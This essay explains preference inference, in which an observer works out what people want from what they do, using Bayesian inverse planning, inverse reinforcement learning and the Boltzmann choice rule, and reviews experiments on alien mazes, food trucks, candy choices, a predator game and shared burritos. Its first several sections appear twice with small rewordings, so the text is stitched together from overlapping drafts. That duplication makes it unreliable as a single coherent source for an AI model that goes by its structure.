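# Inferring What People Want from What They Do, and Whether Machines Can Do the Same

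## What it means to infer a reward from behaviour

Preference inference is the task of using the behaviour of a person, or any other agent, to work out what they want. People do it constantly. Someone who sees a neighbour pass one café and enter another further down the street will usually conclude, without being told, that the neighbour prefers the second. Since the late 1990s, researchers in two fields have described this reasoning mathematically. Cognitive scientists use the mathematics to explain how people understand one another, and machine-learning researchers use nearly the same equations to build programs that estimate people's preferences from records of their behaviour.

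In both fields the observer, a person or a machine, tries to infer a reward, which is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome or state. Neuroscientists also use the word for a signal in the brain, but the inferred number is part of the observer's model of the agent. It can be useful even if nothing inside the agent corresponds to it.

### States, actions and planners

A state is the situation an agent is in, such as standing outside the near café. An action is something the agent can do there, such as going in or walking on. An action takes time, effort or money, and in a simple case its value is the reward it leads to minus a penalty for what it takes. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The planner is the process that turns the agent's rewards and beliefs into actions. Nobody can see this process, so the observer has to assume a planner.

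Most of the mathematical work puts these pieces into a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choices. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build theirs from a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. They then attach a reward to each state. The value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted reward the agent can expect afterwards if it keeps choosing well. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, give golf as an example. The state includes the hole, the score and the position of the ball, an action is a choice of club and shot, and every shot subtracts 1 from the total reward.

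### Stated, revealed and implicit preferences

A reward is a number, whereas a preference is a comparison between two things. Stated preferences are those people report when asked, and revealed preferences are those an observer infers from their choices. The idea of revealed preference comes from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Economists largely declined to go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), but they kept the method of inferring preferences from choices. In its simplest version, X counts as at least as good as Y for a person who chooses X from a set of options that includes Y.

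That definition applies to whole options. The neighbour has revealed a preference for the far café plus a long walk over the near café plus a short one, which is not quite the same as liking the far café's coffee. The method also requires choices to stay consistent when the available options change, and sometimes they don't. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest named Erna politely declines the last piece of fruit, an apple, but would take it if the basket also held an orange. Taken at face value, her choices imply that she prefers no fruit to an apple and also an apple to no fruit.

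An implicit preference is one that a person has not stated but that their behaviour, or the traces it leaves, gives evidence of. This behaviour includes acts that few people would describe as choosing between options. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, consider someone who switches off a robot in a panic. That person could have left it running, so the robot can treat the act as a choice of stopping over whatever it was about to do. Shoes lined up in a hallway are also evidence of a preference, because somebody took the trouble to line them up.

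Being able to infer a reward from behaviour doesn't show that the brain computes one. The economist Milton Friedman compared economic agents to a skilled billiards player, who makes shots as if he had mastered the geometry, though he may never have studied it. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, challenge the default assumption in much of neuroeconomics that the brain scores each option on a common scale and compares the scores. Researchers have found many neurons whose activity tracks estimated value, but Hayden and Niv reply that the same activity could reflect attention, vigour or a plan to act, and that an animal might learn directly what to do without scoring the options. They also note that a simple rule of thumb can make someone reliably choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. No single set of values for A, B and C can reproduce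 these stable preferences.

### One walk past a café

Suppose the near café is worth 2 to the neighbour, and the trip there subtracts 1 from that value, while the trip to the far café subtracts 3. The observer considers two hypotheses. Either the neighbour likes the far café, which is then worth 6, or the neighbour is indifferent between the cafés and the far one is also worth 2. The near café has a net value of 1 under both hypotheses. The far café has a net value of 3 if the neighbour likes it and −1 if the neighbour is indifferent.

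The neighbour walks to the far café. Bayes' rule gives the effect of this on the observer's beliefs:

P(reward | actions) ∝ P(actions | reward) × P(reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The middle term is the likelihood, which is how probable the walk would be if that reward were the true one. The last term is the prior, which is how plausible that reward was before the walk. Multiplying the two for each candidate reward, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1, gives the posterior on the left. Cognitive scientists call this inverse planning, because it works backwards from the observed actions to the rewards that would have led a planner to take them. In machine learning, estimating a reward function from observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL.

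The likelihood has to come from a planner, and the usual choice is the Boltzmann choice rule, which makes an action's probability proportional to exp(β × its value):

P(action) = exp(β × value of the action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

The number β represents how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows the agent comes closer to always taking the best option. Baker and colleagues describe β as the level of determinism in the agent's actions, and Jeon and colleagues describe it as a measure of how rational the person is. Ramachandran and Amir, who write α for it, treat it as the observer's confidence that the agent can choose well. I think this last description best reflects the fact that the number often comes from the observer.

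## What it means to infer a reward from behaviour

Preference inference means working out what a person or other agent wants from what they do. People do it constantly. Someone who sees a neighbour pass one café and enter another further down the street will usually conclude that the neighbour prefers the second. Since the late 1990s, researchers in two fields have described this reasoning mathematically. Cognitive scientists use it to explain how people understand one another, and machine-learning researchers use nearly the same equations to build programs that estimate what people want from records of their behaviour.

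In both fields, the observer (a person or machine) tries to infer a reward, which is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome or state. Neuroscientists also use "reward" for a signal in the brain. The inferred number is part of the observer's model of the agent, and it can be useful even if nothing inside the agent corresponds to it.

### States, actions and planners

A state is the situation an agent is in, such as standing outside the near café. An action is something the agent can do there, such as going in or walking on. An action has a cost in time, effort or money, and in a simple case its value is the reward it leads to minus that cost. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The planner is the process that turns the agent's rewards and beliefs into actions. The observer can't see this process, so they have to assume a planner.

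Most of the mathematical work puts these pieces into a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choices. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build theirs from a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. They then attach a reward to each state. The value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted reward the agent can expect afterwards if it keeps choosing well. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, use golf as an example. The state includes the hole, the score and the position of the ball, an action is a choice of club and shot, and each shot subtracts 1 from the total reward.

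### Stated, revealed and implicit preferences

A reward is a number, whereas a preference is a comparison between two things. The obvious way to learn someone's preferences is to ask, and the answers are called stated preferences. Revealed preferences, an idea from economics, are inferred from a person's choices. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Economists largely did not adopt this definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), but they kept the method of inferring preferences from choices. In its simplest version, X counts as at least as good as Y if the person chooses X from a set of options that also contains Y.

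That definition applies to whole options. The neighbour has revealed a preference for the far café plus a long walk over the near café plus a short one, which is not quite the same as liking the far café's coffee. The method also requires choices to stay consistent when the available options change, and sometimes they don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who politely declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit, but would take it if the basket also held an orange. Taken at face value, her choices imply that she prefers going without to having an apple in the first case, and the reverse in the second.

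An implicit preference is an unstated one for which a person's behaviour, or its traces, gives evidence. The evidence can come from acts that few people would describe as choosing between options. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, consider someone who switches off a robot in a panic. That person could have left it running, so the robot can treat the act as a choice of stopping over whatever it was about to do. Shoes lined up in a hallway are also evidence of a preference, because somebody took the trouble to line them up.

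Inferring a reward from behaviour doesn't show that the brain computes one. The economist Milton Friedman compared economic agents to a skilled billiards player, who makes shots as if he knew the geometry, though he may never have studied it. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, challenge the default assumption in much of neuroeconomics that the brain scores each option on a common scale and compares the scores. Researchers have found many neurons whose activity tracks estimated value, but Hayden and Niv argue that the same activity could reflect attention, vigour or a plan to act, and that an animal might learn directly what to do without scoring the options. They also note that a simple rule of thumb can make someone reliably choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, a pattern that no single set of values can reproduce.

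### One walk past a café

Suppose the near café is worth 2 to the neighbour. Getting there subtracts 1 from its value, while getting to the far café subtracts 3. The observer considers two hypotheses. Either the neighbour likes the far café, which is then worth 6, or the neighbour is indifferent between the cafés and the far one is also worth 2. The near café has a net value of 1 under both hypotheses. The far café has a net value of 3 if the neighbour likes it and −1 if the neighbour is indifferent.

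The neighbour walks to the far café. Bayes' rule gives the effect of this on the observer's beliefs:

P(reward | actions) ∝ P(actions | reward) × P(reward)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the prior, which is how plausible each reward was before the walk. The middle term is the likelihood, which is how probable the walk would be if that reward were true. Multiplying the two for each reward, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1, gives the posterior on the left. Cognitive scientists call this procedure inverse planning, because it works backwards from the observed actions to the rewards that would have led a planner to take them. In machine learning, estimating a reward function from observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL.

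The likelihood has to come from a planner, and the usual choice is the Boltzmann choice rule, which makes an action's probability proportional to exp(β × its value):

P(action) = exp(β × value of the action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, the agent gets closer to always choosing the best option. Baker and colleagues describe β as the level of determinism in the agent's actions, while Jeon and colleagues describe it as a measure of how rational the person is. Ramachandran and Amir, who call it α, treat it as the observer's confidence that the agent can choose well.

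With β = 1, a neighbour who likes the far café walks there with probability e³/(e³ + e¹), which is 0.88. An indifferent neighbour does so with probability e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e¹), which is 0.12. If the observer started with equal priors, the posterior probability that the neighbour likes the far café is 0.88/(0.88 + 0.12), which is 0.88. (The posterior equals the likelihood here only because the far café is ahead by 2 under one hypothesis and behind by 2 under the other.) A more sceptical observer, who started with a 1 in 10 prior that the neighbour likes the far café, would end up at 0.45.

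If the neighbour makes the same walk the next day, the observer multiplies the likelihoods, and the posterior under equal priors rises to 0.98. Ramachandran and Amir justify this multiplication by assuming that the agent follows one fixed policy, which does not change with time or with what happened earlier. A neighbour who goes back on Tuesday only out of habit, because Monday's visit went well, breaks that assumption, and multiplying the likelihoods then overstates the evidence from the second walk.

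An inferred reward also yields predictions. After one walk, the observer should expect the neighbour to choose the far café again with probability 0.79, the average of the two hypotheses' predictions weighted by the posterior. If roadworks then raise the penalty for reaching the far café from 3 to 6, the prediction drops to 0.24, because even someone who likes the place would usually settle for the near one. A program that had only copied the neighbour's route would still predict the long walk. Predicting behaviour when circumstances change is the main practical reason to infer rewards. Researchers can test an inferred reward by held-out prediction, which means checking it against behaviour they did not use to estimate it.

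### How much depends on the assumed planner

Suppose the observer thinks the neighbour is absent-minded and sets β to 0.1. The same walk now has probability 0.55 if the neighbour likes the far café and 0.45 if not, so the posterior probability that the neighbour likes it is only 0.55. The observer would need to see ten such walks to become as confident as someone who assumes β = 1 would be after one.

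| Assumed β | Walks seen | Probability of the walks if the neighbour likes the far café | Probability if indifferent | Posterior for liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The neighbour's behaviour is the same at both settings of β, so the disagreement comes entirely from the assumed planner. At the other extreme, an observer who takes the neighbour to be infallible can treat the walk as a hard constraint that the chosen option is at least as good as every alternative, as Jeon and colleagues show for choices in general. The far café must then be worth at least 4, since 4 − 3 equals the near café's value of 1. The economist's revealed preference is therefore a limiting case of the Boltzmann rule.

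The data cannot settle both β and the scale of the reward. Only the product of β and value enters the rule, so halving β and doubling every reward and cost leaves all the probabilities unchanged. More general proofs also show that behaviour alone underdetermines reward. In practice, researchers often fix β in advance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) analyses a standard baseline of this kind for data from several demonstrators of unequal skill. The researcher assigns each demonstrator a β according to a declared skill level before fitting the reward.

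β is only one part of a planner. Baker and colleagues imagine a woman walking down a street who suddenly turns and runs back. A model in which people pursue one fixed goal can explain this only as noise, with a low β. If the model lets goals change, she may have changed her mind, and if it allows subgoals, she may have posted a letter and set off on her next errand.

The observer also has to guess which options the agent had, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. In the café example, if the near café was shut that morning and the neighbour was going to get coffee somewhere, the walk was certain under both hypotheses, so the posterior stays at 0.5.

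People also behave differently when they want someone to learn from them. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes an experiment in which people crossed a coloured grid to reach a goal, losing points on some tiles. Some participants only did the task, while others also tried to show an onlooker which colours were safe. A standard IRL algorithm estimated the rewards better from the second group's paths.

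### Two lines of work

Machine-learning research on this question starts from a problem Stuart Russell posed in 1998, which is to find the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in varied circumstances, its sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave early algorithms that assumed the observed behaviour was optimal. The approach appealed to engineers because some rewards are hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the example of driving, where nobody can easily specify how to weigh the various aims against one another, and estimated the weights from an expert's demonstrations instead.

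Ramachandran and Amir dropped the requirement that the expert be perfect. They also computed a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single answer, because a typical problem contains too little information to pick one. A year later, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) presented another probabilistic version, based on the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the least committal distribution that still fits the demonstrations.

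Cognitive scientists came to the same mathematics from philosophy and psychology. Daniel Dennett had argued that people explain one another by a principle of rationality, expecting an agent to pursue its desires efficiently, given its beliefs. Baker and colleagues turned this into a Boltzmann planner and inverted it to infer goals from actions. In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a simple maze with a wall and three marked goals, and rated at various points how likely each goal was. When the wall had a gap and the dot went round it anyway, people rated the goal directly beyond the gap as less likely. They were reasoning from the route the dot didn't take, much as an observer does with the near café. The model that best matched their ratings let the dot's goal change along the way, with β at 2.0. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*,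 then proposed that even young children assume others weigh rewards against costs.

The two lines of research share a planner, a prior and Bayes' rule, though not every IRL method uses all three. They differ in their data. Ho and Griffiths write that cognitive scientists want to explain how people draw quick conclusions from a few observations and a lot of background knowledge, while engineers often have large sets of expert demonstrations and would rather not tune a model by hand.

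They also tend to check their answers against different things. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on simulated agents whose rewards they had generated, so they could measure how far each estimate was from the true reward. Baker's group compared their model with human ratings. A close match is good evidence about how people interpret movement, but people could all misread a neighbour in the same way, and a model that matched their ratings would be wrong too.

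Both lines are also limited by how they represent reward. Jara-Ettinger (2019), in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, points out that someone getting coffee may want the drink or the company of friends, and may skip a better but more distant shop because of a meeting. A single reward value for "the far café" combines the value of the coffee with the value of the company. It predicts tomorrow's walk well but fails when the friends start meeting somewhere else.

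### Two senses of transfer to machines

This kind of inference could apply to machines in two ways. A program could watch people and estimate what they want, or someone could watch a machine and infer what it is trying to achieve. Ho and Griffiths discuss both, because a robot that works among people needs to infer their wishes and take into account what they will conclude from its movements. Some roboticists therefore design robots whose movements make their goals easy to recognise.

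A program might estimate the neighbour's taste in cafés very accurately and have no tastes of its own. Bayes' rule will also give a posterior over rewards for anything an observer can describe as choosing among options, including a thermostat, so finding a reward that fits a machine's behaviour is weak evidence that the machine wants anything. Philosophers disagree about what more it would take. Mentalists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents them, hold that preferences are states of mind, which humans and perhaps higher animals have and machines lack, even if machines behave as though they are choosing. Functionalists identify a preference by the role it plays in producing behaviour, and on some versions of that view a machine's preferences are real if the best theory of its behaviour has to include them. On those versions, whether a machine has preferences is at least partly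 an experimental question, since researchers can check whether a reward they fitted in one setting predicts what the machine does in another.

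## Food trucks: how adults read a preference from a walk

Inverse planning is partly a claim about how people interpret one another's behaviour. To test it, psychologists show people a short piece of behaviour, ask what the agent wants, and compare the answers with the posterior of a model given the same behaviour. They usually measure the match with a correlation, where 1 means that the model's predictions rise and fall exactly in line with people's ratings and 0 means that the two are unrelated. Most of the agents are shapes on a screen that don't want anything, so there is usually no true preference to check the ratings against.

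### Aliens in a maze

In the maze experiments that Baker and colleagues published in 2009, the moving dot represented an intelligent alien crossing a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, with goals marked A, B and C. The researchers made 99 clips, varying the alien's route, the position of C, and whether the wall in the middle had a gap.

They compared four models. Three are planners that follow the Boltzmann choice rule and incur a small penalty for each step. The fixed-goal model allows one goal per path, the changing-goal model lets the goal change after any move, and the subgoal model allows a stop on the way. The fourth is a simple heuristic that uses only the latest move and favours whichever goal that move approached.

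| Model | Experiment 1: current goal (16 people) | Experiment 2: goal at an earlier point (16 people) | Experiment 3: next route (23 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment the heuristic did almost as well as the best planner. This isn't surprising, since in most clips the alien walked straight to a goal and so moved towards it at every step. The two models' ratings differed in the few clips where the alien ignored a gap in the wall. By the tenth step its latest move suited A and B equally, so the heuristic rated them about the same, while people took the unused gap into account and rated A nearly twice as likely as B. When the alien turned towards B on the next step, people switched to B straight away. The fixed-goal model still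 favoured A, because the whole detour counted against B.

In the second experiment, people watched a longer stretch of the path and then rated which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. The fixed-goal and subgoal models did badly because people's answers varied along the path, while a model with one constant goal must produce the same answer for every point.

In the third experiment, people saw up to four routes by the same alien and then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. If the earlier routes all bent through the same empty square, people expected the next one to do so too, even when this took the alien well out of its way. A large detour was stronger evidence than a small one, because it is harder to explain by chance. Only the subgoal model matched these judgements. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route, while the changing-goal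 model treated each bend as a change of goal and so predicted more such changes.

No single model fit people's ratings best in all three experiments, and the best β varied from 0.5 in the second experiment to 5.0 in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that people assumed noisier aliens in the second experiment partly because the instructions said that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go. The results support inverse planning as a general method, but the researchers had to use the ratings to work out which kinds of goal and how much noise people had assumed in each task.

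### A hungry student on campus

The aliens could see the whole maze, so observers could infer their goals without considering their beliefs. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) drops that simplification. In its scenario, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from a Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food truck. The campus has two parking spots, so at most two of the three trucks can come on any day, and one spot may stay empty. The student can see the near spot from his office, but a building hides the far one.

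In the central example, the Korean truck is in the near spot and the Lebanese truck is in the far one. The student comes out and sees the Korean truck. He walks past it and round the building until he can see the far spot. He sees the Lebanese truck there, turns round, and goes back to the Korean one.

Observers conclude that he likes Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, even though the Mexican truck isn't in the scene. He walks past the Korean truck, which suggests that he hoped for something better, and he turns back when he sees the Lebanese truck, which rules out Lebanese. Observers also conclude that he probably expected to find the Mexican truck, since the detour makes little sense otherwise.

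An observer's conclusions about the student's preference and his belief depend on each other. Suppose a Korean lunch is worth 6 to the student and a Mexican lunch 10, and that looking behind the building takes 2 off the value of whichever lunch he ends up with. If the Mexican truck is there, he gains 4 before subtracting the 2, so the walk is worthwhile only if he thinks the chance of this is above 1 in 2. If a Mexican lunch is worth 16 to him, he gains 10, and a chance above 1 in 5 is enough. He might therefore take the same walk because he mildly prefers Mexican food and is confident the truck is there, or because he strongly prefers it and thinks there is a small chance. An observer who wants to infer the preference has to consider both at once, which is called joint inference.

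The planner for this is a partially observable Markov decision process, an extension of the standard model in which the agent may not know the full state and has to act on beliefs about it. For a single move, Bayes' rule becomes:

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

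Desires here are rewards, one for each truck, and a percept is what the student can see. The first term on the right is the Boltzmann choice rule, applied to what the student now believes. The second covers how seeing an empty spot or a truck should change his beliefs, the third covers what is in his line of sight, and the last is the prior. At each step the model updates the probability of every combination of belief and desire, so the probability that he likes Mexican food rises when he passes the Korean truck and again when he turns back.

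In a large set of such scenarios, sixteen people rated how much the student liked each truck and what he initially believed about the far spot. In a second experiment, 176 participants could not see the carts, and the agent could see a cart only when it was in his line of sight. Participants knew that he preferred Afghani food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghani and Burmese carts might each be shut. They had to work out from his path where each cart stood.

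In the second experiment, one path lets an observer work out where all three carts are. The agent looks at the north spot, walks on until he can see the west spot, then returns to the north and eats there. The north cart can't be an open Afghani one, or he would have stopped at once. He never looked east, so he must already have known he couldn't get Afghani food, which means the Afghani cart is in the west and closed. He went back north, so that cart is Burmese, and the Colombian cart is in the east. Most people gave this answer, and the model's answer matched theirs.

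| Model | Desires, experiment 1 | Beliefs, experiment 1 | Cart locations, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing either beliefs or the effort of walking from the model also made its estimates of desire worse, as one would expect if people infer these things together. The movement heuristic was the worst of the four models at desires, but it complicates this account because it matched the full model on beliefs. However, its ten weights were fitted directly to people's ratings, and its belief predictions fell into two clusters, so it separated high ratings from low ones without capturing the differences within each group.

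The 0.91 correlation for desires is also weaker evidence than it looks. Baker and colleagues analysed 73 scenarios, but these fell into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. Desire ratings hardly varied within a type. Once the researchers controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios had no detectable relationship with those ratings, so the evidence on desires comes from about seven situations. For beliefs, a modest relationship remained. The researchers also left out five scenarios in which the path didn't fit a rational agent, so the correlations provide little evidence about how people interpret behaviour that looks irrational.

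Baker and colleagues make the related point that if people plan well when they walk to lunch, an observer who assumes good planning will often be right. The same observer may misread people by making that assumption in areas where they plan badly.

### What the chooser turned down

In a variation of the student's walk, the far spot is empty. He passes the Korean truck, looks behind the building, and goes back. Observers still conclude that he wanted something other than Korean food, but they can't tell whether it was Lebanese or Mexican. In the original version, they could infer that he wanted Mexican food because he saw the Lebanese truck and turned back.

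*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) studies this effect in choices that don't involve walking. In its introductory example, Alice orders a boxed lunch with an aubergine sandwich. If no other box had that sandwich, she probably likes it. If her box was also the only one with a cookie, she may have accepted the sandwich to get the cookie.

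The first experiment used 47 choices of this kind. Every chosen option contained an item called X, and participants ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for X. In one, somebody takes a single piece of candy X and turns down four others, A, B, C and D. In another, somebody takes a bag containing X, A, B and C and turns down a single piece of D.

The model adds up the values of the items in each option and applies the Boltzmann rule. Suppose that every candy is worth 1, except that X is worth 3 to people who love it. Someone who loves X picks it over the four single candies with probability 0.65, and someone with no favourite picks it with probability 0.20. With equal priors, the posterior that the chooser loves X is 0.76. In the other case, almost anyone would take four candies over one. The probability is 0.99 for someone who loves X and 0.95 for someone with no favourite,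 so the posterior is 0.51 and the observer learns almost nothing from the choice.

The same layout can support a different inference if the items are unpleasant. Let each item be an electric shock worth −1, and let X be either an ordinary shock or one so mild that it counts as 0. Few people would take four shocks including X over a single ordinary one, but the probability is 0.12 for someone who finds X mild and 0.05 for someone who finds it an ordinary shock. After seeing someone take the four, an observer assigns a probability of 0.72 to X being mild, because a mild X would help explain why anyone would accept the larger bundle.

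Older theories in social psychology handled such cases with a list of cues. For example, under correspondent inference theory, which Jones and Davis proposed in 1965, a choice is more informative about an attribute when the rejected options lack it. Jern and colleagues agree that such cues are sensible, but point out that the theory doesn't include a complete list of them or a way to settle conflicts between them. In their model, the cues follow from the assumption that people tend to choose what they value more. The model's predictions agreed with people's rankings of the 47 choices. In a second experiment, which repeated and extended a 1974 study by Newtson, the model also accounted for a result that the earlier theories could not explain. In a third experiment, people didn't expect others to choose perfectly, which is a reason to keep β finite in a model of the observer.

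### Predicting a predator in new surroundings

Ratings of what an agent likes don't show whether people can use what they infer. In *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat* (Wise, Charpentier and colleagues, 2023), people played a game in which they steered a robot around a grid to collect coins while a blob-shaped monster moved about. The monster's reward depended on only one of three features: trees, red ground or the robot itself. Participants knew that it had one preference, but in the first experiment they didn't know which.

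The 150 people in that experiment played several games, each on a different map with the same monster. Before every move, they predicted where the monster would go. Their predictions were well above chance and improved from one game to the next. At the end of each game they rated how much the monster liked each feature, and 99.3% of them did better than expected for someone who had learned nothing. The researchers had set the monster's true reward, whereas the dots in the mazes had none, so this experiment shows both that people inferred the reward correctly and how they did it.

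A person could predict the monster's moves by learning its habits, such as a tendency to keep going left, or by working out what it wanted. A model that predicted moves from the monster's reward fitted people's predictions much better than models that learned its moves directly. A mixture of the two did best, with an average weight of 0.87 on the reward-based part. But the researchers gave that part the monster's true reward weights, so the fit shows that people made predictions as if they knew the preference and leaves open how they learned it. The researchers' best model of the learning, which tests candidate sets of weights against the monster's moves, explained only about 9% of the variation in people's ratings, though every rival they tried did worse than predicting the average.

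In a second experiment, 80 people knew from the start that the monster liked trees, though it would still eat the robot if their paths crossed. Participants could head for a rich cluster of coins or a sparser one. They tended to avoid the rich cluster on maps where the monster's route to the trees ran through it, but most went in on maps where the monster would miss the cluster or pass through it quickly. The model that best matched their moves simulated the monster's route several steps ahead.

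In Wise and colleagues' third experiment, which had 280 participants, people who had to work out the monster's preference spent about as much time among the rich coins as people who were told it. But a monster that chose its moves partly at random made people more cautious. Knowing what an agent wants is evidently less useful for planning when its behaviour is noisy.

People can also use an inferred preference to decide whom to copy. A vegan in an unfamiliar restaurant has little reason to copy a committed meat-eater's order, even if the meat-eater knows the menu well. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2025), in *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning*, found that people in a virtual task chose whom to imitate partly by using earlier choices to infer who shared their tastes.

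### Sharing a burrito

The truck, candy and monster examples leave out who else is there, which affects many everyday choices. Two people who bite from the same burrito might both be hungry, or they might be a couple. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) extended the model to cover this in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*. They ran six preregistered experiments, with methods published in advance, on 1,554 people in total.

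Their model treats the pair as a single agent whose actions can be uncomfortable as well as tiring:

value of an action = reward − effort − discomfort

discomfort ∝ risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Risk here means how much an action exposes two people to each other's saliva, touch or private information. Intimacy runs from 0 (completely formal) to 1 (completely intimate), and γ sets how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy rises. The discomfort of biting from the same burrito therefore depends on the relationship, but the physical effort of fetching a knife is the same for everyone.

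An invented example shows how the terms interact. Suppose two people can leave without eating, which is worth 0, fetch a knife and cut the burrito in half, or take turns biting it. The burrito is worth 2 to them, or 4 if they are very hungry. Fetching the knife subtracts 0.5 if it is close by and 3 if it is far away. Taking turns biting subtracts 3 if they are colleagues and nothing if they are a couple. An observer who thinks they are equally likely to be colleagues or a couple then sees them take turns biting.

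| Situation | Probability of biting if a couple | Probability if colleagues | Posterior for couple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knife close by, mildly hungry | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Knife far away, mildly hungry | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| Knife far away, very hungry | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Biting from the same food is weaker evidence of a relationship when hunger and inconvenience explain more of the behaviour. Participants reasoned this way too. They read short stories, such as one about two people at a basketball game with enough cash for only one hot dog, and gave ratings before and after learning what the pair did. They judged the pair to be closer after the two bit from the same food, but less so if the pair badly wanted the food or if cutting it would have been a nuisance.

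People also reasoned in the other direction. When they knew the relationship, they took sharing as stronger evidence of wanting the food if the pair were formal, and refusing to share as stronger evidence of indifference if the pair were close. If a formal pair bit from the same food, people were more likely to think there was no cutlery nearby. The same broad pattern held in the last two experiments, which replaced food with things like lip ointment, blankets, salaries and unlocked phones.

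To see which terms people's judgements depend on, Chen and colleagues compared the full model with two simpler versions. One kept reward and effort but left out discomfort, like the food-truck model. The other kept only discomfort, so in effect it treated bodily or personal exposure as a direct sign of closeness. They fitted each model to 15 stories and used it to predict the sixteenth. Averaged over stories, the full model's predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.991 in the two studies that asked about desire for food, 0.987 in the two that asked about relationships between people sharing food, and 0.988 in the two without food. Neither simpler version reproduced the whole pattern. When the full model's weights were estimated from the food stories alone, its predictions still correlated at 0.977 with judgements of the stories without food.

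Correlations between averages hide a lot of disagreement among individuals. In the first study, differences between stories and conditions accounted for only 37% of the variation in individual answers. The preregistered plan put more emphasis on held-out likelihood, a stricter measure of how probable a model makes each person's answers to a story not used to fit the model. Chen and colleagues later made this a secondary measure and reported it alongside the correlations.

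The full model looks less dominant under the stricter measure. In the two studies where people knew the relationship and judged both desire and physical surroundings, the preregistered analysis showed no clear advantage over the version without discomfort. An advantage appeared only after the researchers changed how the model weighed unchosen actions and gave every version the same set of unchosen actions. In the study that asked only about the relationship, the full model was 0.08 log units per participant ahead of the discomfort-only version and more than 4 ahead of the version without discomfort, which could not have done well because it has no way to represent a relationship. The experiments are good evidence that people take discomfort into account and that desire and effort affect how they do so, but for individual answers the benefit of combining all three is sometimes small.

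### Where the options come from

All these inferences depend on what the agent could have done instead, and in the earlier experiments the researchers supplied a list of the alternatives. The alien could move in eight directions or stay put. The student had three possible trucks and two parking spots. Jern and colleagues drew the rejected candies on the page. Participants had the same information as the model, so the comparison between them was fair. Outside a laboratory, observers don't get such a list. *Evaluating the Inverse Decision-Making Approach to Preference Learning*, a forerunner of the candy study, gives the example of a friend who goes to see a comedy. What an observer can infer about the friend's taste depends on what else was showing, which the observer may not know.

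Chen and colleagues used a language model, Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, to list the unchosen actions. They gave it the story, what the pair did and the question put to participants, and asked what else the pair had realistically been choosing between. Llama usually proposed two to four alternatives. In separate prompts, it scored each action from 0 to 6 for how fully the action achieved the pair's goal, how much effort it took and how much it exposed them to each other. These prompts listed the actions in random order and didn't say which one the pair had taken. The researchers generated the alternatives 20 times for each version of each story and passed the results to the inverse-planning model, which did the inference.

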